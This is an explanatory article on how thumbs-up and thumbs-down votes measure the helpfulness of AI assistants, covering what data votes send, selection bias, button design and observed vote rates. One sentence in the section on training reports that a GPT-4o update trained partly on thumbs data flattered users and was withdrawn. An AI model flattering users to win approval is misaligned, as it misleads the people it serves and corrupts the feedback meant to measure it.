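# Thumbs-Up and Thumbs-Down Votes as a Measure of How Helpful a Deployed AI Assistant Is

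## What the vote buttons record and what they are used for

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers written requests in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Most assistants show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon with each answer, and users may click one or neither. The companies that run the assistants count the clicks and treat them as a sign of how helpful the answers are.

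A *response* is one answer by the assistant, and a *vote* is one voluntary click by a user on either thumb. Votes, star ratings and written comments are *explicit feedback*, meaning judgements that users give on purpose. *Implicit feedback* is what a company infers from users' behaviour, such as when a user rephrases the same request three times.

The buttons have become close to standard. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative-AI features and found a way to give feedback in 32 of them, typically a two-way vote and most often a pair of thumbs. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* directs users to a pair below each response, labeled "Good response" and "Bad response". The design guidelines in *Generative AI feedback*, from Amazon's published set of interface components,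 Cloudscape, use the thumbs to ask whether the response was helpful. The thumb fills in after a click, and a thumbs-down also opens a short form that the user can complete or dismiss. Frik and colleagues likewise found that companies nearly always asked for negative feedback in the products they inspected, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail.

### What one click sends

The click itself records only up or down, but the data sent with it varies a great deal. According to Kilo's *Message Feedback*, a click in that coding tool sends the vote, the names of the model and its provider and, for some responses, a request number that lets the company match the vote to a session.

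The large assistants collect far more. When a user votes in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the conversation. A vote in the Gemini app also sends Google the conversation, uploaded files, and any personal content that Gemini took from connected apps. Trained reviewers examine this material, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. On AI Studio, Google's site for developers, the record also includes the model and its parameter settings, according to Google's *Feedback* policy.

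A vote can also override a privacy setting. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations train future models, but if they vote on a response, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Similarly, Anthropic does not train on business customers' chats by default, but a vote allows it to.

Users seem to know only part of what is recorded with a vote. Frik and colleagues interviewed 13 eBay users who tried a prototype feedback tool. Many expected a thumbs-down to send the AI's output and the preceding conversation, but only two mentioned data they had not typed in themselves, such as their location or purchase history. A sample of 13 people from one shopping site can't show how common this gap in understanding is, but the gap is easy to believe because several of the products the researchers inspected showed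 their privacy notice only after the vote was sent.

The stored conversation lets a team see what people were voting on, but the team may have fewer ordinary chats to compare it with. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations, used conversations that people had voted on to trace trends from late 2024 to late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for a shorter time. Once the ordinary chats are deleted, nobody can check how the voted ones differed from them.

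### Votes and paid ratings

Companies also pay people to judge responses. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model generates two responses to one prompt and a human rater picks the better one according to set criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta object that annotators who follow guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. This is a fair objection, because a user had a real reason to ask and may find out whether the answer worked, while an annotator usually has to imagine both.

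The company chooses which responses an annotator sees, so it can draw them at random and get a judgement on every one. Users choose which responses to vote on, and most of the difficulty in interpreting votes comes from that selection. Frik and colleagues call user feedback "potentially more representative" than the ratings of trained annotators. The word "potentially" is needed because, although the votes come from real users, they come only from those who choose to vote, and only on the responses they choose.

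### What the counts give and what they leave out

In a hypothetical month, an assistant shows its users 100,000 responses and receives 420 thumbs up and 180 thumbs down. From these counts we can calculate that users voted on 0.6% of responses and that 70% of the votes were thumbs up, but not what share of all the responses users found helpful.

| Quantity | Definition | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
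| Vote rate | votes divided by all responses shown | 600 / 100,000 = 0.6% |
| Approval share | thumbs-up votes divided by all votes | 420 / 600 = 70% |
| Helpful share | responses that helped the user, voted on or not, divided by all responses shown | unknown |

The figures are made up, but the vote rate is realistic. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found votes on 0.6% of turns in Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. Because a conversation has several turns, the same votes appeared in 2% of conversations, so a vote rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts turns or conversations. Sharma and colleagues treat each vote as applying to a whole conversation, but their "thumbs positivity rate" is otherwise the same as the approval share.

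A team wants to know its assistant's helpful share, but it observes the vote rate and the approval share. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, formalize this problem with three yes-or-no variables for each response *i*. *Y*ᵢ is 1 if a human would rate the response satisfactory, *R*ᵢ is 1 if the response received any feedback, and *F*ᵢ is 1 if that feedback was positive. The approval share is the average of *F* over the responses with *R* = 1. At best it estimates E[*Y* | *R* = 1], the share of satisfactory responses among those with a vote, but the team wants E[*Y*], the share among all responses.

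The approval share matches the helpful share only if receiving a vote has no statistical connection with being satisfactory. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that the two are connected, with unhappy users more likely to vote. This causes *selection bias*, error that arises because the responses voted on differ from those not voted on. A larger product with sixty thousand votes from ten million responses would measure the approval share more precisely, but if the same sorts of people voted for the same reasons, the gap between the approval share and the helpful share would be just as large.

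"At best" is needed because the formula also requires *F* to match *Y*, so that a thumbs-up always marks a satisfactory response. Users can vote up out of politeness, or down because something else annoyed them. Collecting a vote on every response would remove the selection bias but not these mismatches.

### Watching, comparing and training

Companies put votes to three main uses, and the helpful share matters to them in different degrees.

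One use is tracking quality over time. A team plots the approval share, or the number of thumbs down, by day or week and investigates when it changes. The team does not need to know what share of responses are helpful, as long as the kinds of people who vote and their reasons for voting stay roughly constant. Small changes are still hard to see. In August 2025, Claude users began to report worse responses, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company could not at first tell these reports from normal variation in user feedback. The reports continued, and an investigation opened late that month found three infrastructure bugs. Much the same happened in March 2026. Anthropic explained that several changes had each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Both accounts concern user reports in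 general, not only votes, but a chart of votes has the same noise.

The voters may also change while the assistant does not. Sharma and colleagues found that certain troubling kinds of conversation became more common in Claude's voted data during 2025, but they could not rule out a shift in who was giving feedback. They point out that as models improve, people may file fewer complaints about plain failures, which would make everything else a larger share of the voted sample.

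Votes also help companies choose between versions. In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in its small-scale tests of new models. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 54-day A/B test at Google Labs of two versions of a tool that designs app screens, each given to a tenth of the users. Each version generated about 2.2 million screens. The old one drew 430 thumbs-down votes and the new one 366. The new version's rate per thousand screens was 14.6% lower, but the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, ran from a fall of 32.8% to a rise of 3.5%, so the votes were not enough to tell whether the new version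 was better.

Zhang and colleagues divided the number of thumbs-down votes by the number of screens rather than by the total number of votes, so their measure falls both when fewer users are dissatisfied and when equally dissatisfied users click less often. Random assignment makes the users of the two versions alike at the start, but it doesn't guarantee that the two versions prompt them to vote equally often.

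Finally, votes supply training data. Developers usually use them to build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which responses people will like and then scores the assistant's responses during training. Han and colleagues built one from the heart emoji that users of Meta's assistant can attach to a response, which is similar to a thumbs-up. They labelled each of a million responses 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. This treated every response without a heart as a negative example, although users may not react to an excellent answer. They then trained assistants using a weighted combination of this model's score and separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live users.

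OpenAI has also trained models on votes. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that it used feedback from ChatGPT's interface on non-factual responses, along with other labelled data, to make GPT-4 invent less than its predecessor. The company also used thumbs data to train the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users. Training requires the stored conversations, because a model cannot learn from vote counts alone, but an A/B test needs only the counts.

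### From a response to a vote

To vote on a response, the user has to read it, judge it, notice the buttons, decide to click and choose a thumb. A response gets no vote if the user stops at any of these steps. The order is simplified, since a regular user knows where the buttons are before reading anything.

Many users skim a response or stop reading once they have what they need. If the vote buttons are below the text, a user who stops halfway through a long answer may never see them. *SkillChain* (2026), a paper on a shopping assistant, uses a "full-read rate", the share of sessions in which the user scrolls to the end of the response. It pairs this rate with time spent on the page, because users can also reach the end by scrolling quickly.

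Users cannot always tell whether an answer is good by reading it. Someone who asks for a cake recipe will find out only after baking the cake, an hour or two later and long after leaving the page. Others judge the answer immediately and get it wrong. Nam and colleagues note that a user may be frustrated by a correct response they do not understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly incorrect.

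In a May 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 78 respondents who had never given feedback why not. The most common reason, given by 34.6% of them, was that they did not know they could. These were early users and not a random sample, and the buttons have since become more familiar. Frik and colleagues still found the buttons harder to notice in products that hide them behind a menu or show them only when the pointer hovers over the answer. The owner of a company account can also switch the buttons off for everyone in it, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*, and then no response in that account can receive a vote.

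Users who have an opinion and see the buttons may still not vote. Nam and colleagues attribute the scarcity of votes in Cider Chat to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Companies sometimes discourage voting too. Google tells AI Studio users not to submit feedback on conversations that contain sensitive, confidential or personal information, so the votes of users who comply will leave out whole subjects.

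Users may not vote if they can't decide which thumb to choose, for example when an answer is half right, or right but rude. Participants in the eBay study disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the text they were reading or to the whole feature. Some of those asked to imagine a harmful response passed over the thumbs at first and looked for a way to report it.

These losses multiply. If each of the four steps before the choice of thumb let through about 28% of the responses that reached it, and every user who got that far picked a thumb, 0.6% of responses would end in a vote. The real steps are surely unequal, but a very low vote rate can arise without any single drastic loss. A low rate does not by itself distort the approval share. If helpful and unhelpful responses dropped out at the same rate, the 600 votes would be a small but fair sample. The share is distorted when the two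 drop out at different rates, as when users go straight back to work after a good answer but stay at the screen after a bad one, annoyed and with the buttons in view.

In the invented month, 99,400 of the 100,000 responses received no vote, and the counts do not show why. The record is the same whether nobody read the answer, the answer solved the problem so well that the user closed the window, or the answer was wrong and the user believed it. Of the 600 responses that did receive a vote, 70% have a thumbs-up, but this does not show what share of all 100,000 helped.

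## Designing the buttons and the question they ask

A team designing the buttons decides what they refer to, where they appear, what label they have, how many grades they offer and what happens after a click. Each choice affects who votes and what the vote means.

Most of the direct evidence on these choices comes from a study by Frik and colleagues, a joint project of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and eBay. The researchers first recorded how 32 products collect feedback, including the wording, the icons and whether users can take a vote back. Ten were dedicated AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the rest were AI features in shops, search engines and other services, including six of eBay's own. Next, 24 eBay employees, among them designers, engineers and legal experts, each scored three products from a set of 12 against 11 usability criteria. Finally, 13 eBay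 buyers and sellers tried a clickable prototype. Each watched a video of an eBay AI feature, imagined that it had gone wrong in a particular way, and showed the interviewer how they would report the problem to eBay.

This is a good way to find out what confuses people, but a poor way to estimate how often they would vote, because the interviewer asked every participant to give feedback and the researchers didn't measure vote rates. There were also few participants. All were eBay users aged 36 to 70, and five used the site's AI features less than once a year. Two of the four authors work for eBay, but the other two planned, ran and analyzed the user tests.

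### What the user is rating

A vote can be about one response, a whole conversation or the product. Frik and colleagues found that requests for feedback on an entire chat were much rarer than requests about a single text response. SAP's design guideline *AI User Feedback* describes thumbs beside a single component and a form that pops up when the AI has finished. It recommends the form when the AI's work concerns the whole screen. A pop-up reaches people who would never have looked for a button, so its answers come from a different group of users, and a team should not add them to the votes from the thumbs.

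Users do not always rate what the designer intended. The eBay participants disagreed about what the thumbs applied to even when the screen showed a single generated item. When a feature returned text together with recommended listings, some thought the thumbs below applied to the listings, some to the listings and the text, and some to the whole feature. eBay's own experts were just as divided. Placing the thumbs on top of an image led more participants, but not all, to think they applied to that image.

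When some users vote on the answer and others on the product, differences between kinds of answers can look smaller than they are. Suppose 80% of votes on an assistant's coding answers and 60% of votes on its travel answers would be thumbs up if every vote were about the answer. If a quarter of the votes in each group are instead about the product, and half of those are thumbs up, the coding share becomes 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%, and the travel share becomes 57.5%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, although the answers are the same. A team could correct for this if it knew what fraction of votes were about the product, but a click doesn't record that.

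The form's wording can help users understand what they are rating. Most participants preferred a heading that named the feature, such as "eBay's AI Shopping Assistant", to one that only invited them to share their thoughts. But if a team counts votes per response, naming the product may lead users to rate the whole product, so "this response" would be safer. Frik and colleagues also suggest separate, labeled thumbs for each part of a complex answer, though they had not fully tested this and their experts feared that users would still mix the buttons up.

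### Where the buttons are

All 13 participants noticed thumbs below the AI's output, and they found them faster there than above it because they read the screen from top to bottom. Some overlooked thumbs laid over an image because the icons blended into the picture. The participants were looking for a way to give feedback, so we should give less weight to all 13 noticing the thumbs below the output than to some missing the thumbs over an image.

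Some phone apps require a long press and then a choice from a menu to give feedback, much like buttons that appear only when the pointer hovers over the answer. Frik and colleagues found that giving feedback generally took more steps on mobile than on the web, and that a few products offered no way to do it on mobile. Testers of *FeedAIde* (2026), a feedback tool that opens when the user shakes the phone, had a similar complaint, and several asked for something more noticeable.

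Some participants who wanted to report a serious harm skipped the thumbs and looked in menus, so Frik and colleagues recommend putting a "Report a problem" option there in addition to the thumbs. This is sensible, but it moves some of the worst responses out of the vote count, so a team that adds the option may see its approval share rise even if its assistant's responses haven't improved.

In 2012, Wikipedia tried moving its feedback form, which stood at the end of each article and drew little activity even though the site had almost half a billion readers a month. According to The Signpost's *Technology report* (2012), the developers tested a link that stayed in the bottom right corner of the screen on a small subset of articles. They were sure it would bring in more feedback, but they wanted to know whether the feedback would be good and whether the link would draw people away from editing.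 *Making peripheral participation legitimate* (2013), a paper on field experiments with the same tool, concluded that readers' contributions were valuable as long as the poor ones remained easy to pick out.

Making the thumbs buttons more prominent could affect the quality of the votes, because it may attract people with weaker opinions and cause more accidental taps. The vote rate would go up, and the approval share could rise or fall even if the assistant stayed the same.

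### Labels, thumbs and stars

Many products show the thumbs without text. eBay's experts were split on this, with some liking the simplicity. But participants noticed the buttons more when they had a text label, especially a bold one. Vague labels such as "Report" or "How'd we do?" left it unclear what the user was supposed to judge.

When votes are used to measure helpfulness, the button's label serves as the survey question. Cloudscape's thumbs are meant to record whether the response was helpful, but the label appears only when the pointer rests on the button, so a user on a touchscreen may never see it. Gemini's labels, "Good response" and "Bad response", cover more than helpfulness, since an honest "I don't know" can be a good response without helping the user.

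Frik and colleagues advise against the labels "Helpful" and "Not helpful" because these words could lead users to think about usefulness and forget about bias or harm. That is good advice for a team that wants to hear about every kind of problem. A team estimating the helpful share needs a narrow question that everyone understands in the same way, and it can collect reports of harm through the separate menu option. Changing the label later breaks the comparison with earlier months.

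The tone of the request may matter less for the number of votes than designers hope. eBay's experts found some forms "transactional" and flat, and the study recommends friendlier wording that explains what users gain. *From Interaction to Collaboration* (Rafner, Guloy and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard chatbot with one that presented the exchange as a collaboration between human and AI. Participants who used the collaborative version gave significantly more detailed feedback, but there was no significant difference in willingness to give it. The measures were small in scale, so they could have missed a modest effect. The two versions also collected feedback in different ways, so the framing alone may not explain the extra detail.

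Frik and colleagues tried several alternatives to plain thumbs, and participants mostly disliked them. Five stars had "too many shades of gray", in one participant's words, and it was unclear what they applied to. A text link was easier to miss and did not allow a one-click vote. Some participants were unsure how a flag next to the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down. Two grades lose information about answers that are half right, but the helpful share counts each answer as either helpful or not, so a team with star ratings would still have to decide whether three stars counts as helpful.

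The best field evidence on the scale comes from film ratings on Netflix, which tested thumbs in place of stars with hundreds of thousands of users in 2016 and received 200% more ratings (Samuelson, *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*, 2017). In a statement quoted by Tubefilter (2017), Netflix explained that people thought stars contributed to a public average, as on shopping sites, but knew that thumbs taught the system their own tastes. Business Insider's *Netflix has replaced its 5-star rating system with 'thumbs up, thumbs down'* adds that stars tended to put people into "critic mode".

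If Netflix is right, much of the increase came from users believing they were answering a different question, one whose answer benefited them. Users of an AI assistant usually have less to gain from voting. According to Cloudscape, their feedback benefits the product team and does not directly benefit them. Even if the vote rate in the invented month tripled to 1.8%, users would still not have voted on 98.2% of responses.

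No one seems to have published an equivalent of the Netflix test for an AI assistant, although a company could easily run one. It would randomly assign users to one of two button designs and give both groups the same model. Because the responses would be equally good on average, any difference in approval share beyond chance would come from the buttons. The team would learn how much its approval share depends on the design, but not which design gives the more accurate figure.

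Some products ask users to compare responses instead of grading one. Google's AI Studio occasionally shows two responses side by side and asks which is better. In 2023 ChatGPT asked users who had regenerated a response whether the new one was better, worse or the same. Of the 526 respondents to Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 62.9% had answered that question and 76.0% had used the thumbs. Comparisons are useful for choosing between models, but they should not count toward the approval share because the preferred response may still be useless to the user.

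### Reasons and comments

Many products ask users to explain their vote. Only 29.0% of the same respondents had ever written a comment, and the proportion is probably lower among ordinary users, because the survey sought out people who gave feedback. Choosing from a list of reasons takes less effort than writing a comment. The eBay prototype offered eight reasons after a thumbs-down, and most participants found that number reasonable. The study recommends six to eight, with "Other" at the end.

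Most participants either assumed they could choose only one reason or weren't sure, although the form allowed more than one. Several also thought "Not what I was looking for" was vague and that a thumbs-down already conveyed it. If users generally think this way, the counts of reasons will understate plain unhelpfulness and make more specific faults look more common than they are.

Users and product teams also understand the terms differently. eBay's experts had trouble telling "irrelevant" apart from "inaccurate". Participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, and those who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Frik and colleagues therefore propose merging three of the categories into two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful".

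A reason missing from the list will rarely appear in the counts. Every list the researchers inspected covered the quality of the output, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content. ChatGPT's form in 2023 had boxes based on "helpful, honest, and harmless", and OpenAI had publicly asked for reports of harmful output. Even so, Cooper and Zafiroglu found that social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives for writing a comment. They attribute this to the design of the feedback system. Another possible reason is that most of these users had not come across a harmful answer.

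Richer forms of feedback get more information from willing users. *FeedAIde* asks follow-up questions that fit what the user was doing in the app, and testers rated the ease of reporting at 3.71 out of 4, against 2.86 for an ordinary text box. *Feedback by Design* (2026) had 20 people do writing tasks with ChatGPT and with FeedbackGPT, an interface built to make feedback easier. According to Adobe's *Better AI requires better human collaboration*, their written feedback rose from 242 to 585 characters per turn, but took more mental effort. These people were guiding the AI while working with it, so they had a clear reason to write feedback. Neither experiment measured how many users would answer extra questions about a response they had already finished with.

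### When one thumb is easier to use than the other

The approval share is a fair measure only if satisfied and dissatisfied users have the same opportunity to vote, and some designs don't give them that. OpenAI says that in its Playground, a site where developers try out models, members of an organization that has turned on feedback sharing see a thumbs-down button on each response but no thumbs-up, so the approval share there would be 0% however good the model was.

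This problem is harder to spot when it affects only part of a product. Frik and colleagues found products that asked for both kinds of feedback on the web but only for negative feedback on mobile. Suppose that half of the votes in the invented month came from the mobile app, with the same split as elsewhere, and that the team then removed the app's thumbs-up button. It would lose 210 of the 420 thumbs up and keep all 180 thumbs down. The approval share would fall from 70% to 210 / 390, or about 54%, even though users' opinions of the responses had not changed.

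Many products open a form only after a thumbs-down, which can bias the count the other way, toward approval. In the eBay prototype, votes counted only if users pressed "Send" on the form, and the researchers warn that people who think they must give details may leave without sending anything. If a third of the 180 dissatisfied voters gave up at such a form while every thumbs-up went through immediately, the count would be 420 thumbs-up to 120 thumbs-down, an approval share of about 78%.

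A team can avoid the worst distortions from button design by making both thumbs equally visible on every device and saving the vote at the first click, before any form opens. It should also record clicks and completed forms separately, so that the effect of redesigning the form isn't mistaken for a change in the assistant.

### What to store with each vote

A vote is of little use unless it is stored with the exact version of the model that wrote the response, because companies often run several versions at once and a fall in the approval share may come from only one of them. When AI Studio users compare responses side by side, Google stores the model and the responses they could choose from. A team should also record the device and the version of the buttons, for the reasons above.

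It also needs a record of the responses that received no vote, and of whether the user could have voted on them. According to Google, Gemini users must sign in to give feedback, and owners of some company accounts can turn the buttons off. If 20,000 of the 100,000 responses in the example month had appeared without buttons, the vote rate among the rest would be 600 votes / 80,000 responses, or 0.75%, instead of 0.6%. Comparing the topics, lengths and models of the unvoted responses with those of the voted ones is also the first step in allowing for selection bias.

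The user's earlier votes show whether a few people dominate the count. If one user had cast 40 of the 180 thumbs-down votes, the approval share among everyone else would be 75%. Earlier votes also help distinguish a bad response from a user who votes everything down. But keeping this history can conflict with privacy promises. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID and says it does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. One compromise would be to store with each vote only how many times the user had previously voted up and down.

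The log should record whether the user changed the vote. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that ChatGPT did not let users change their votes in 2023, even if they had learned something new since voting. The eBay prototype showed an "Unsend" link for six seconds, but many participants did not notice it until the interviewer pointed it out. They were also unsure what it would mean if clicking a filled thumb emptied it. Frik and colleagues conclude that the thumbs are least confusing if they lock once the feedback is sent, and they recommend a separate way to take it back within five to ten seconds.

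A brief chance to undo a vote lets users correct a mis-click, but it doesn't help a user who discovers an hour later that the code does not run. The later judgement is a better measure of helpfulness, so there is a good case for letting people change their vote and storing both votes with their times. How to do this without confusing users is still an open design problem.

How much a reviewer can learn from a vote depends on how much of the conversation the company keeps. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless it was copied into the chat. This protects the user's files, but a reviewer who sees a thumbs-down on a summary may not have the document it summarized. In the Playground, OpenAI receives the conversation only up to the rated response, so a later message explaining what went wrong would be missing.

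### What users are told about the conversation

Most of the products that Frik and colleagues inspected did not explain what would happen to feedback, who would see it or what data would go with it. If there was a "Learn more" link, it usually led to a general page about the whole product. All 13 participants found the researchers' own notice generally clear, though some admitted they would be unlikely to read it in real life.

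When the researchers showed participants in the eBay study a switch for leaving out their user ID, most did not mind sending it, a few doubted that the switch would do anything, and some preferred to include the ID so that eBay could contact them. The testers of *FeedAIde*, however, wanted to know whether their reports would be anonymous. The difference may be due to what people were sharing. A complaint about a product listing reveals much less than a long conversation with a general assistant, and the eBay researchers advise other companies to test anonymous feedback with their own users.

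Frik and colleagues recommend a short notice next to the "Submit" button. This works if nothing leaves the device until the user presses "Submit". But a team that wants to count people who ignore the form must record the vote at the first click, and if that click also sends the conversation, the notice comes too late. The company could save only the vote at the first click and ask for the conversation separately, or put a short notice beside the thumbs. Either would respect the user's choice better, but people with the most private questions, such as those about their health or debts, would probably be the first to hold back.

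## How often users vote and why most do not

The clearest recent count comes from Cider Chat, Google's internal coding assistant. Nam and colleagues randomly sampled 372 developers who had each sent it more than ten requests between March 10 and May 11, 2025. In those nine weeks, they sent about 36,000 prompts in about 6,300 conversations. Each response had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the developers voted on about 200 responses in about 120 conversations.

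Those votes covered the 0.6% of responses and 2% of conversations mentioned earlier. On average, each developer received 97 responses and cast about half a vote. The sample leaves out light users because the researchers set the ten-request cutoff near the median for the more than 10,000 people who had used the assistant. Light users may vote more or less often than regular ones.

### Rates from other assistants

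Other first-hand figures range from a small fraction of a percent to almost half of all responses. At the low end, users gave a thumbs-down to about 0.02% of screens from the app-design tool that Google Labs tested. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant receive a heart, which users can give only by holding a finger on the message and then choosing the heart. Both of these figures count only one kind of vote, so the full vote rates may be higher.

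The highest rate comes from Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), who tested ten chatbots that answered German patients' questions about rheumatic diseases in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, users gave a "like" or "dislike" to 2,671 of 6,291 responses, or 42.5%. Many users had heard of the chatbots from their rheumatologists or from patient organizations, and the researchers had told users that the data would serve research. Most of those who filled in a questionnaire had a long-term illness that the chatbot was about. Few products have users like these, so an ordinary product team can't count on a rate close to this.

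Two other medical chatbots asked users directly for a rating, so their figures are not vote rates. In *Experience developing a pediatric medical chatbot in Singapore*, the chatbot asked short questions at the end of each session, and from 2022 to 2024 users answered after 6% to 7% of the sessions it handled alone. *Evaluating the Usability of an HIV Prevention Artificial Intelligence Chatbot in Malaysia* reports thumbs ratings in 127 of 393 interactions (32.3%). That chatbot asked at random, so the percentage depends on how often it asked as well as on how willing users were to answer.

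The most complete figures, which are also among the oldest, come from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022 as a research project. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analyzed 227,637 conversations from its first three and a half months, all from people who had agreed to share their data. They found that users voted on 4.5% of the bot's messages. An earlier analysis in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper that introduced the system, gives figures for its larger version that add up to 7.0% of turns. The drop may mean that people try the buttons while a product is new and then lose interest, but the two analyses did not cover the same users.

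| Assistant and period | Source | Share of responses | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cider Chat, March to May 2025 | Nam and colleagues | 0.6% | 2% | at most 32% |
| Meta's assistant, hearts only | Han and colleagues | 0.1% | – | – |
| German rheumatology chatbots, September 2025 to January 2026 | Wilhelmi and colleagues | 42.5% | – | – |
| Singapore pediatric chatbot, 2022 to 2024, rating requested at the end | *Experience developing a pediatric medical chatbot in Singapore* | – | 6% to 7% | – |
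| BlenderBot 3, August to November 2022 | Xu and colleagues | 4.5% | 19% | 31% |

For the big consumer assistants, data on votes are easier to find than vote rates. Sharma and colleagues give monthly sample sizes and positivity rates for votes in Claude. *Working with AI* (2025) uses 100,000 conversations with at least one vote, sampled from American users of Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. Users therefore voted in at least 100,000 conversations, but the vote rate could be high or very low, depending on the total number of conversations. The researchers did most of their analysis on a separate random sample of all conversations because they feared strong selection bias in the voted ones.

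Software vendors often quote a vote rate of 1% to 3%, usually without a source or a denominator. None of the per-response rates in the table falls in that range, although Cider's 2% of conversations does. *Feedback mechanisms are terrible data sources* (Au, 2026) draws on two decades of collecting product feedback and puts typical response rates lower, often at "fractions of a single percentage point" of the times a request appears on screen. This is one practitioner's impression, but it is consistent with Cider. In the invented month of 100,000 responses, a team that planned for 1% to 3% would expect 1,000 to 3,000 votes but get 600.

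### Responses, conversations and users

To convert a rate per response into a rate per conversation, we need the average number of responses in a conversation and the average number of votes in those conversations that have any:

share of conversations with a vote = vote rate × responses per conversation ÷ votes per voted conversation

In Cider Chat, the unrounded vote rate was 200 / 36,000 = 0.56%, and conversations averaged 5.7 responses. The 200 votes fell in 120 conversations, an average of 1.67 each. The formula puts the share of conversations with a vote at 0.56% × 5.7 ÷ 1.67 = 1.9%, which Nam and colleagues round to 2%. If every vote had come from a different conversation, the share would have been 3.2%. With Cider's ratios, the 100,000 responses in the invented month would come from about 17,500 conversations, and the 600 votes would fall in 360 of them, again about 2%.

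The share of users who voted is harder to work out because Nam and colleagues do not report how many of the 372 developers ever clicked a thumb. Votes in 120 conversations can come from at most 120 people, or 32% of the sample, but they could also come from a few dozen people who voted often. A team that wants to know how many people its votes represent has to count voters directly.

Xu and colleagues report that BlenderBot 3 users voted on 4.5% of messages and in 19% of conversations, and that 31% of users voted at least once. Conversations averaged about 12 bot messages, and those with any votes averaged nearly three votes. Per response, BlenderBot's voting rate was about eight times Cider's 0.6%. Comparing BlenderBot's 31% of users with Cider's 0.6% of responses would make the difference look more than fiftyfold.

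The share of conversations with a vote can also change when users' willingness to vote does not. Longer conversations are more likely to contain a vote because users can vote on each response. Wilhelmi and colleagues found higher feedback rates in longer sessions, which could be partly due to these extra chances to vote. If an update let an assistant solve problems in three responses instead of six, the share of conversations with a vote would probably fall, and a team might wrongly conclude that users had become less willing to vote. Dividing the number of votes by the number of responses avoids this problem.

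Even when measured per response, the vote rate depends on what people use the assistant for. About a quarter of BlenderBot's conversations contained many messages that a safety filter had flagged, often because users were testing or insulting the bot. People in those conversations voted on about 3.1% of messages, compared with 5.0% in the rest. According to Han and colleagues, hearts on Meta's assistant are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A vote rate for a whole product therefore averages over subjects and users whose rates may differ greatly.

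### What ChatGPT users said in 2023

In the May 2023 survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, 76.0% of respondents said they had ever used the thumbs. This is not a vote rate, because a single click was enough for a yes and the researchers sought out people who gave feedback. They advertised on forums for active ChatGPT users and AI developers, and they screened paid participants with a question about feedback.

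Of the 400 who had used the thumbs, 53.3% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Cider's figure of 0.6% may be so much lower partly because one visit to ChatGPT can include many responses, so a person who votes once per visit would still leave most of them without a vote. People may also remember voting more often than they did.

Daily users were more likely than others to have voted, although the association was weak. The survey cannot show whether they are more willing to vote or have just had more chances to, because they have also received more responses. If everyone voted on 0.6% of responses at random, a person who had received 10 responses would have about a 6% chance of having voted at least once, and a person who had received 500 would have about a 95% chance.

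Of the 78 respondents who did not give feedback, 34.6% did not know they could, 26.9% lacked the time or interest, 21.8% were satisfied and felt no need to, and 9.0% were unsure how. One person (1.3%) was dissatisfied but did not believe feedback would lead to improvements. With so few people, chance could move the larger percentages by about ten points in either direction. The respondents were also mostly young men, so the survey is better evidence of what reasons exist than of how common each one is today.

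### Testing the explanations

Poor visibility cannot be the main cause of low voting, at least for products with rates like Cider's, despite the 34.6% who did not know about the feedback option. Suppose that 34.6% of an assistant's users do not know about the buttons, that they use the assistant as much as everyone else, and that the overall vote rate is 0.6%. The users who do know then vote on 0.6% / 0.654 = 0.92% of the responses they receive. If the company told everyone about the buttons, and the newly informed users voted as often as the others, the overall rate would rise to 0.92%, a useful increase from 600 votes to about 920 in the invented month. More than 99% of responses would still have no vote.

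Nam and colleagues instead say that developers don't vote because it interrupts their work. They did not ask the developers, but the explanation fits their finding that about 8% of turns expressed approval or annoyance in their wording. A developer who types "this still doesn't work" is complaining but also asking for a fix, whereas a thumbs-down only delays the fix. Au describes being similarly irritated by a one-click question while ordering lunch, and spending extra time looking for a way to avoid answering it. However, that question blocked the screen, unlike the thumbs under a response.

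The effort of clicking probably does not explain why most users don't vote, since 95.1% of the ChatGPT survey respondents who had given feedback found it easy. Interruption may well stop some users from voting, but many others seem not to care enough to vote even after they have finished their work. The Singapore chatbot put its questions at the end of the session, and users still skipped them more than 90% of the time.

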